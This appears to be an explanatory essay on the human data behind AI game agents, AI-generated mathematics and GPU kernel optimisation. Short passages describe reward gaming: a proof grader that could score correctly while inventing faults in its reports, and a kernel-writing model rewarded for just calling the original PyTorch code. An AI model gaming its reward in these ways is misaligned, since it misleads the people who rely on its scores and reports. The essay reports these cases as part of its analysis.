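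The seven-player results were very different. Each game had one copy of one program and six copies of another. If all seven were equally good, each would score about 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, combines search with networks trained on human games, while DipNet imitates human players without any search.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the lone copy |
|---|---|---|
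| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA (first training run) | DORA (second training run) | 7.5% |
| DORA (second training run) | DORA (first training run) | 3.2% |

DORA plays well only with the population it trained with, so its problem is not specific to human players. SearchBot did badly among copies of DORA, but DORA also scored slightly below an equal share among copies of SearchBot, so it is not simply the stronger player. DORA beat an equal share among the weaker DipNets, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much there. Perhaps the most revealing result comes from two DORA runs that used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. Each did very badly among copies of the other.

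Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the difference to Diplomacy having several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose France and Germany can take a province only if one attacks and the other supports. If everyone expects France to attack, Germany does best to support, and vice versa, so each arrangement is a stable convention. But if France has learned one convention and Germany the other, either both attack or both support, and they fail to take the province.

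If a game had ten independent choices of this kind, with two equally good options each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of conventions. Self-play would settle on one of them largely by chance. The resulting program would coordinate perfectly with its copies, but on average it would fail to match people's conventions on five of the ten choices.

More computation would not remove the problem. A longer run can make a program better at using its conventions, but all 1,024 sets earn the same score in self-play, so the score can't guide the program towards the set people use. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the problem would remain even with infinite computing power and memory. Its clearest example is that two copies of a program that had to invent a way to talk to each other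 would almost certainly not invent English.

This difficulty arises when a program has to cooperate with players who learned separately from it. Having more than two players isn't enough to cause it. Self-play has worked in six-player poker, where players have little to gain from cooperating. It has also worked in Dota 2, a video game between two teams. Teammates share all their information, so each team is in effect a single player.

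### Making human play part of the objective

Starting from human games and then using self-play, as AlphaGo Master did, helps only a little in Diplomacy. In the 2022 experiments, several programs played opponents drawn from a mixed population of agents. DORA scored 13%, and a version that started from human games but could then change freely scored only 15%. A third version, which kept taking its candidate moves from the original human-trained network during self-play, scored 20%. When Bakhtin and colleagues compared programs at successive stages of training, the one that started from human games but was not kept close to them became worse at predicting what people would do. Self-play did not reward it for keeping human conventions when other conventions worked as well among its copies.

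Human play therefore has to stay in the objective for as long as training lasts. A method called piKL does this by giving the program credit for a move's value and subtracting a penalty for straying from human habits. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose move a, as estimated by a network that imitates human games, and let u(a) be the value of the move. The program chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximise

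Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The sum after λ is zero if the program plays exactly as people do, and grows as it departs from them. The number λ sets how much that matters. At the maximum, the program can't gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. This requires u(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) to equal the same constant, c, for every move. Solving for π(a) gives τ(a) × exp((u(a) − c)/λ), and since c is the same for all moves, it only affects the scaling. The rule is therefore to choose moves in proportion to

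(human probability) × exp(value/λ).

Suppose people choose a move with value 0 90% of the time and a move with value 0.5 the other 10%. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e^0.5 = 0.165, so the program plays the second move 15% of the time, only slightly more often than people do. With λ = 0.1, the second weight becomes 0.1 × e^5 = 14.8, and the program plays that move 94% of the time. A small λ lets the program correct human mistakes when the difference in value is large enough.

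When two moves have the same value, the exponential factors cancel and the program chooses between them in the same proportions as people. In the France and Germany example, where both arrangements are equally good, it would favor whichever one people use more often. Self-play couldn't reveal which one that is. RLHF uses the same kind of penalty.

Diplodocus, the program that Bakhtin and colleagues built on this rule, applies it during both training and play. The network that imitates people stays fixed throughout. Diplodocus models the other players as a mix, with some staying close to human habits (high λ) and others giving more weight to value (low λ). It usually chooses its own moves with a very low λ, so it predicts broadly human behaviour from the others but searches for the strongest reply. In the test against the mixed population, its two versions scored 28% and 29%.

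A simpler program, BRBot, learned the best reply to the imitation network and scored 18%. An imitation network makes blunders that people rarely make, and a program trained only against one can learn to rely on those blunders.

### Tests with people

Diplodocus then played people in a set of 200 games, each with six humans and one of four programs. Each program played 50 games. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts, and none of them knew which player was the program. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games.

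| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

High and Low refer to the values of λ in training. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended about the first 80 games too early. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is more convincing, at 14 points with a standard error of about 5. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

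Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, but Hanabi is purely cooperative. In the two-player version, the partners try to play cards of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each can see the other's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Good players read more into a hint than it literally says. Two copies of a program might come to treat "this card is red" as an instruction to play the oldest card, which would confuse a human partner.

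In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hu, Wu and colleagues trained a program called piKL3 on about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. They used the piKL rule with several values of λ to model human players at different levels. They then trained a partner for those models, with a penalty for departing from human play, and added search to prevent serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. For comparison, they trained a simpler partner, without the penalty, to play well with a model that simply imitated people.

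In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played with both programs and with a human expert they didn't know. They averaged 17.2 points with piKL3, 16.7 with the simpler program and 14.5 with the human experts. The difference between the two programs was too small to mean much. But the volunteers who were experts averaged 23.1 with the human experts and only 19.3 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share conventions from their forums and discussion channels. Experts also tend to play on sites other than BoardGameArena, so the training data may have contained few of their games.

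In the second experiment, experts played repeatedly with the two programs, for over 110 games with each. They averaged 22.2 points and got a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the simpler program. Neither difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 for the average and 0.058 for perfect games).

Both programs had learned from human games, so the experiments compare two ways of using such data and don't show what happens without it. Hu and colleagues give an indirect comparison with Hanabi programs that other researchers designed to cooperate with strangers without any human data, for example by avoiding arbitrary conventions. Paired with a network that imitates people, those programs score about 16 points out of a maximum of 25, while the two that learned from human games score about 23. The tests used slightly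 different imitation networks, and Hu and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair because the other programs had no human data to learn from. But seven points is a large difference in this game, which suggests how much human data helps.

### Starting aid or part of the goal

In the video game StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar needed human games for a different reason. It needed them to get started, and it had a penalty for straying from human play, much like the one in Diplodocus. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, such penalties, including AlphaStar's, have usually been meant to help a program explore and learn from fewer games, not to help it cooperate with people. A one-on-one StarCraft match is a two-player zero-sum game, so AlphaStar had no partner whose conventions it needed to learn.

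Human data that only helps a program get started can be replaced, at least in principle. DORA found good orders among more than 10²⁰ possibilities by making small changes to promising ones, and hand-designed rewards guided the Dota 2 program through a similarly large number of options. A better method of exploration might one day replace human data in StarCraft. But in Diplomacy and Hanabi, human data helps define the goal, because the program needs it to learn which of many equally good conventions its partners will follow.

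Human data can be a starting aid or part of the goal, and one way to tell which is to imagine that the human players had different habits. In StarCraft, a minimax strategy would stay the same and still guarantee a fair result. In Hanabi, the best hint could change completely, and the program would need new data from the people it was going to play with. Another test is to remove, late in training, the penalty for departing from human play. If human data is only a starting aid, the program should keep its level or improve, but if it is part of the goal, the program should slowly become a worse partner for people, even as its self-play score rises.

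## Which human contributions does AI mathematics still use?

A mathematician can ask for a numerical answer, a formal proof or a prose proof. If the question is what the first 100 odd numbers add up to, a program can check the answer by comparing it with 10,000. If someone writes a proof that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. If the proof is in ordinary prose, as most published mathematics is, a reader has to decide whether it holds.

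The first two kinds of task are easy to check reliably, so models have largely been able to learn them with few or no worked solutions from people. Developers have also trained models to do much of the marking of prose proofs, though experts first had to show the models how. All of this training has relied on problems, definitions or rules that people wrote. People also have to confirm that a model's claimed proof of a new theorem proves the intended statement.

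### Problems with a final answer

DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 suggest that a few thousand examples add little when only the final answer counts. R1's training started with such examples and R1-Zero's used none, yet R1 scored less than two percentage points higher on the AIME 2024 competition, or about half a problem out of 30. R1 also went through more stages of training, so the examples may not account for even that gap.

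The examples did make the reasoning easier to read. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that R1-Zero's solutions were often unclear and could switch between English and Chinese, because its base model had learned from text in both languages. Training did not discourage this, because a checker that compares final answers gives an unclear solution the same reward as a clear one.

People mostly supplied style here. Annotators rewrote some of the model's reasoning to be more conversational, a language model used their versions as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. During the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the share of its words in the right language. This slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer to read solutions in one language.

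Later in its training, R1 produced most of its own examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek had the model write several answers to each question, kept the best, and mixed them with material unrelated to reasoning to make about 800,000 examples in all. Some later developers, such as Olmo 3's, have also kept the supervised fine-tuning stage but taken the worked reasoning from models.

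Someone still has to write the problems and their answers, which is difficult at the highest level. Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When the hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the level saturated, and little more than a year after its release, errors in the experts' answers had become a larger concern than the models' ability to solve the problems.

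People can still contribute questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a set of open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. For example, a problem might be to find a network with certain properties, which is hard to do but easy to verify. Whoever sets such a problem needs to know what would count as a solution, but doesn't need to have one.

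Most research questions don't have this form, because a claim about all numbers or all spaces needs a proof. Even in a contest, a model can reach the right number through a faulty argument.

### Proofs in Lean

A Lean proof is a series of commands that reduce what is left to prove. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to let a false proof past them all, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Authors usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that a community of mathematicians has written over many years, rather than start from the axioms.

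Lean can check a model's proofs exactly, but it doesn't provide an opponent of matching strength, as self-play does in games. This was a problem for an early Lean prover from OpenAI, because there is no obvious way to break a theorem that is too hard into easier ones. OpenAI gave the prover a set of statements of varying difficulty, without proofs. Each proof it found became training data, which helped it prove harder statements. It went on to solve problems from American school competitions and two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

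Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the same idea on a much larger scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025):

1. A network learns from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps of human-written proofs in Mathlib.
2. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It makes many versions of each, for about 80 million statements.
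3. For each statement, the program searches for a proof or a disproof. The search resembles AlphaZero's, with proof steps in place of moves. The network suggests steps and estimates how much work remains, and Lean reports what each step leaves to prove.
4. When Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, training makes its steps more probable.
5. The improved network goes back to the statements that it could not settle before.

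For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof also generates many variants of that problem and runs the same loop on them, which can take days.

The translations used for training don't have to be accurate. If a mistranslation produces the statement "every even number greater than 2 is prime", AlphaProof can learn from refuting it with the number 4. But a mistake in translating a test problem would change the question, so experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, solved a fourth, and together they reached the silver-medal standard.

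The 300,000 human steps are demonstrations that probably led to the program's first successes, as human games did for AlphaStar. After that, the program could improve through practice because Lean checked whether its proofs were correct.

The first AlphaGeometry worked without even that start. Many olympiad geometry proofs depend on a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to show that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can draw a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. Finding such additions is the creative part of the work, and too few human proofs exist in computer-readable form for a model to learn it from them.

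In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues trained a language model only on examples made by a program, with no human text. The program generated random diagrams, and a deduction engine worked out every fact it could about each one. The program then traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram needed to prove it. If the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the fact, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved an added point or line. The trained model then suggested additions to a diagram when the deduction engine needed them to find a proof. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program had solved 10.

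People supplied the engine's rules and the special language for stating problems, and they translated the test problems into that language. That was enough for olympiad geometry because a short list of rules generates an enormous number of interesting facts. In most other branches of mathematics, a random statement is likely to be trivial or hopelessly hard, which is one reason AlphaProof began with problems people had already thought worth posing.

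### Proofs in prose

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model wrote solutions to the IMO in ordinary language and earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. Former medallists graded the work anonymously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The IMO's official judges also graded AI solutions that year, using the same criteria as for contestants, and Epoch AI notes that this went smoothly. AI developers could use a marking system that the olympiad had refined over decades. However, a few experts who can mark solutions to six problems could not mark the millions of attempts in a long training run.

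*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) shows how to train a model to grade proofs. DeepSeek collected about 17,500 contest problems that require proofs and had a model attempt them. Experts graded a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. DeepSeek then trained a language model on the graded proofs to describe each proof's faults and give it a score. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the model's score and s the expert's, so a model that gave 0.5 to a fatally flawed proof would receive a reward of 0.5.

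This reward let a grader give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults in its report. Experts therefore also assessed the reports, and DeepSeek trained the grader to check whether the faults in a report were real. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on DeepSeek's scale, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

DeepSeek then trained a prover with the grader's scores. The prover had to grade its own work too, and its reward was

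0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

A flawed proof earns 0 if the prover's self-assessment rates it as perfect, and 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately describes the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. This scoring rewards the prover for finding its own mistakes, and rewards it more for fixing them before it submits.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the grader needed new examples. DeepSeek produced these by having the grader read each proof many times and keeping only the faults that most checks confirmed. If the grader has a 40% chance of finding a real flaw in each reading, and the readings are independent, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.6⁸) of finding the flaw at least once in eight readings. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

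Human grading thus helped at the start and also defined the standard. Repeated reading catches occasional oversights but not a misconception that every reading shares, so the grader can still drift from what the experts would accept. Contest proofs are also short and use familiar methods. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

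Experts provided that review for one of the best-known AI results. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. Most mathematicians believed that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement, but an OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of better arrangements. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining the proof and why it matters.

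### How much of the 2026 mathematics has anyone checked?

That kind of attention was hard to repeat in October. On the 6th, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

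Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each of the 372 problems has one main result, Lean has checked about 156 of them and the other 216 have only prose proofs. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%. This is a little lower than the 58% without Lean proofs, perhaps because people had checked some of the prose.

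OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

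OpenAI has said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it didn't release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show how much help the model had. So the evidence that AI can now produce research mathematics is stronger than the evidence that it does so without human help.

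A Lean proof can also fail to match the paper it comes with. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code and the written proof do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Readers who study the paper to understand the verified proof may therefore be reading a different proof.

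On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released one of them for experts to examine, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. The table includes the other two. One of these concerns how fast an algorithm can solve a certain logic problem, and SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the reviewers have stressed that they are not certifying it.

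| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Lean proof | Checking by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down | 8 September | Yes, but it differs from the paper | Hansen's team compared the two |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | For about 42% of main results | Three withdrawn and 14 revised |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Yes | A group including two of the hypothesis's authors is examining it |
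| Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October | None public | Five physicists are reviewing an unpublished 1,147-page proof |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | Yes | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it |

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how primes are distributed, has had the most thorough check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's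 statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties, accepted the proof.

Only the first of these checks depends on human understanding, but the others would be worth little without it, because a checker would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. Here, the statement had been public for some time before anyone had a proof it could have been written to fit. Many of the October results concern much narrower questions, so someone may have had to write their formal statements from scratch, and a reader has to check those statements before trusting the Lean proofs. Alpöge also claims the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, but the certificate covers only the classical version.

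### What people still supply

Worked solutions have lost most of their value as training examples where a checker exists. They still help a model write valid Lean, and most of these systems also learned from human mathematics in pretraining. People's ideas may also reach a model in other ways. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on Navier–Stokes and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the effort began only a week before the announcement. If the allegation were true, the result would be much weaker evidence of what a model can do without human solutions.

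AI mathematics still needs problem statements, but developers may be buying fewer of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that "math might be shrinking" as a market for RL environments. This was one person's impression, but it fits with the growing demand for office tasks such as filing expense reports, and with another interviewee's view that mathematics transfers less well to other skills. Labs already have so many problems that their spending on new ones can fall even while the problems remain useful.

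Models may be starting to pose research-level problems as well. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October release, because these were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed them, but Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

Even a list of open problems depends on someone's knowledge of the literature. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). It took a specialist to see that the proofs weren't new, since a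 checker would only have confirmed that they were correct.

Formal libraries used to grow only as fast as people could write them, but this has changed quickly. In November 2026, the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry of about 7,650 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians wrote the original text and have been adding to it since 2005. The company's chief executive told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that one of its Lean experts also had to teach the agents some taste at first, but that they have since acquired it on their own. Taste matters in a library because an awkward definition makes every later proof that uses it harder. Other mathematicians will find out how good these definitions are when they try to build on them.

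Expert grading is now needed for the results themselves rather than for training. Lean can replace a referee's check of the logic, but it can't judge whether anyone will learn from a paper. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts "AI garbage", and a mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said an editor might have thrown another of them straight in the bin. Others were kinder, and one found that the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than he expected. The criticism resembles the complaint about R1-Zero, whose style DeepSeek could repair with a few thousand examples because annotators could follow the solutions. Few people can follow a new proof at the edge of a specialised field, so good examples of how to explain one will be much harder to produce.

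For an earlier group of results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts together with the model, which then formalised the arguments. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. At that price, paying experts to read and explain a proof could easily cost more than finding it.

The choice of what to prove and how to prove it is the hardest contribution to measure. Alpöge is unusually open about this in his account of the Riemann proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the project towards an approach that looked promising, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*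 (2026), he says he is presenting a complete argument before he has mastered the mathematics around it. One successful project can't show whether his choice of direction was decisive or whether Claude would have found the same route unaided.

The October release could have provided better evidence, because it involved thousands of attempts. An independent advisory group on mathematics and AI has urged companies to disclose how they select problems, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. With both disclosures, mathematicians could compare the problems people chose with any that the model posed, and see which led to results that others later used.

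## Has GPU kernel optimisation outgrown human examples?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the type of chip that most AI models train and run on. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Training a large model repeats a few operations a huge number of times, so a faster kernel can save a lot of money and electricity.

Few people can write a good GPU kernel. A GPU has a small amount of fast memory and a large amount of slow memory, and a good kernel moves data between them as rarely as possible. If three simple operations each have their own kernel, the GPU reads the data from slow memory three times and writes it back three times. Combining them into one kernel, which engineers call fusion, requires only one read and one write, so it can be up to three times as fast. Harder improvements can take years. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues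 (2025) point out in *KernelBench* that FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer (the network design behind most language models), came out five years after the Transformer.

A kernel seems almost as easy to check as a Lean proof. A program can run it, compare its output with that of a trusted version, and time both. Attempts are easy to repeat, and the running time gives a graded score. But models may pass too rarely at the start to learn from their own attempts, because their training data contains few kernels. CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, makes up only 0.073% of one popular collection of open-source code.

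Several teams have nevertheless trained models to write fast kernels without expert examples. Checking the kernels has proved harder than it looked, and some of the reported speed-ups weren't real. Lean checks every step of a proof, but a kernel test covers only some of the possible inputs.

### How a kernel gets its score

Suppose PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, takes 2 milliseconds for an operation and a new kernel takes 1. The speed-up is 2/1, or 2x. A kernel that took 4 milliseconds would have a speed-up of 0.5x, which means it was slower than the code it replaced.

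The kernel's output doesn't have to match PyTorch's exactly, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A common rule accepts a value if its error is no more than

τ + τ × |reference value|,

where the tolerance τ might be 0.001. If the reference value is 2, the largest allowed error is 0.003, so 2.002 passes and 2.004 fails. One bad value anywhere in the output makes the whole kernel incorrect, however fast it is.

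Researchers have used both arithmetic and geometric means to average speed-ups, and the two can give very different results. If one kernel is four times as fast as PyTorch and another takes four times as long, the arithmetic mean of their speed-ups is about 2.1x, which looks like a large gain, but the geometric mean is 1x (the square root of 4 × 0.25).

### What untrained models could do

KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang and colleagues released in February 2025, has 250 tasks in which a model must write a faster version of an ordinary PyTorch program. A hundred tasks involve one operation, another hundred a short sequence of operations, and fifty a whole network. The benchmark contains no sample answers. Human-written kernels are still the baseline, because PyTorch passes much of its work to kernels that experts have already optimised.

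The best models of the time beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. They did better when they could see error messages and timings and try again. On the sequences of operations, DeepSeek-R1 went from 36% to 72% within ten attempts. But DeepSeek-V3 never wrote a correct kernel for any of 34 variants of one operation, even with 100 attempts at each, so reinforcement learning would have had no correct kernels to reinforce on those tasks.

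Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding three expertly optimised kernels to the prompt, including a small version of FlashAttention. The models' overall score fell. They copied the more ambitious techniques but often produced code that wouldn't run. When the code worked, the examples seemed to help. OpenAI's o1 used one of the techniques on 77% of the matrix multiplication tasks and wrote faster kernels than it had without the examples, though still slower than PyTorch's. This is only indirect evidence about training, because reading three examples in a prompt gives a model no practice with their techniques.

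### Training on a model's own kernels

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (*Kevin*, 2025) trained a general reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on 180 KernelBench tasks using GRPO, without example solutions. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed-up over PyTorch, and an incorrect one scored zero. A correct kernel that ran in half PyTorch's time would score 2.3, and one that took twice as long as PyTorch would score 0.8.

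At first, the model had one try at each kernel, and its progress levelled off after about 50 steps. Many of its kernels scored zero even though they needed only one small correction to work. The researchers then let it revise each kernel over four turns, and rewarded each turn with its own kernel's score, plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. If three successive kernels score 0, 0.8 and 2.3, the first turn's reward is 0.32 + 0.37 = 0.69, even though its kernel failed.

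The trained model, Kevin, wrote a correct kernel for 82% of 100 tasks outside the training set, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. Its mean speed-up over PyTorch was 1.10x, up from QwQ-32B's 0.53x. These figures count the best of 128 kernels per task, from 16 runs of eight turns each. The average run reached only 0.40x, so Kevin's advantage over PyTorch depended on making many attempts at each task.

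Baronio and colleagues first tried a 7-billion-parameter model, which failed to learn. It wrote working kernels so rarely that the only attempts rewarded were probably those that actually ran the original PyTorch code. A few demonstrations might have helped it past this stage. Instead, the team switched to a stronger model and gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own functions.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with example kernels written by language models. The team fine-tuned a model on the ones that ran correctly, then repeated the process with the model's own kernels. In the last stage, each prompt included two earlier kernels with their scores, and the model had to explain why one was faster before writing a new kernel. On the 250 KernelBench tasks, the mean speed-up was 3.12x and the median 1.42x. The mean is higher because of a few very large gains, the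 largest of which, 120x, adds almost 0.5 to it.

Some of the large gains had little to do with GPUs. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one line, by another matrix. The reference program builds the whole diagonal matrix and multiplies by all the zeros. The new kernel skipped the zeros and ran 64 times as fast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found the same shortcut in the original KernelBench tests, with no special training. A stronger baseline is cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix operations. According to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a successor called CUDA-L2 reportedly beat cuBLAS on the workloads tested.

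A much larger training run followed in March 2026 with *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The team chose reinforcement learning because having experts write enough good kernels would have cost too much. They had a language model combine up to five PyTorch operations into each new task, then removed tasks that were too easy, too slow or too similar to those in KernelBench, which left 6,000. The model being trained could write, compile and time its kernels over as many as 150 turns, and the team gave it a short guide to optimising them.

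Dai and colleagues' first attempt at reinforcement learning collapsed after 17 steps. To prevent this, they fine-tuned the model on its own successful runs before starting reinforcement learning. The final system reached a 2.11x speedup over torch.compile, a PyTorch tool that fuses operations automatically. Without the fine-tuning, it reached only 1.05x before training collapsed. Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training, reached 1.46x in the same environment. Elsewhere, human demonstrations have given models this kind of stable start, but here the model's own successful runs were enough.

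The choice of reward also affected the result. Any kernel more than 5% faster than both ordinary PyTorch and torch.compile got the top grade, however much faster it was. When the team rewarded the raw speed-up instead, the result fell to 1.25x. They think rewarding raw speed-ups favours easy tasks, where very large gains are possible.

| System | Example kernels used in training | Test tasks | Reported speed-up |
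|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | None | 100 tasks outside the training set | 1.10x over PyTorch (mean) |
| CUDA-L1 | Written by language models, then by itself | The 250 tasks it trained on | 3.12x over PyTorch (mean), 1.42x (median) |
| CUDA Agent | Its own successful runs | 250 tasks, with similar ones removed from training | 2.60x over PyTorch, 2.11x over torch.compile (geometric means) |

All three systems used human-written kernels as a baseline and not as training examples, apart from any that the models had seen in pretraining. But neither Kevin's team nor CUDA Agent's trained a second copy of its model on expert kernels, so these results can't show whether such examples would have made the final kernels faster. That comparison would be expensive, for the same reason that Dai and colleagues avoided human examples. There has never been a collection of expert kernels comparable to the thousands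 of expert games available for Go programs.

Expert kernels also go out of date. When FlashAttention's second version moved to the next generation of NVIDIA chips, the share of the hardware it used fell by 47%, and engineers wrote an entirely different algorithm for the new chips. A model trained to imitate the older kernel would have learned the wrong techniques for them. But a test can run on the new chips with few changes, so the model can practise there.

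### Searching for faster programs

A developer can also use a model to search for better programs without retraining it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent announced in May 2025, does this with the company's Gemini models. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. The model reads earlier versions with their scores and proposes changes, and the best results are used in the next round. The search therefore starts from human code, but nobody has to provide an example of the improved program.

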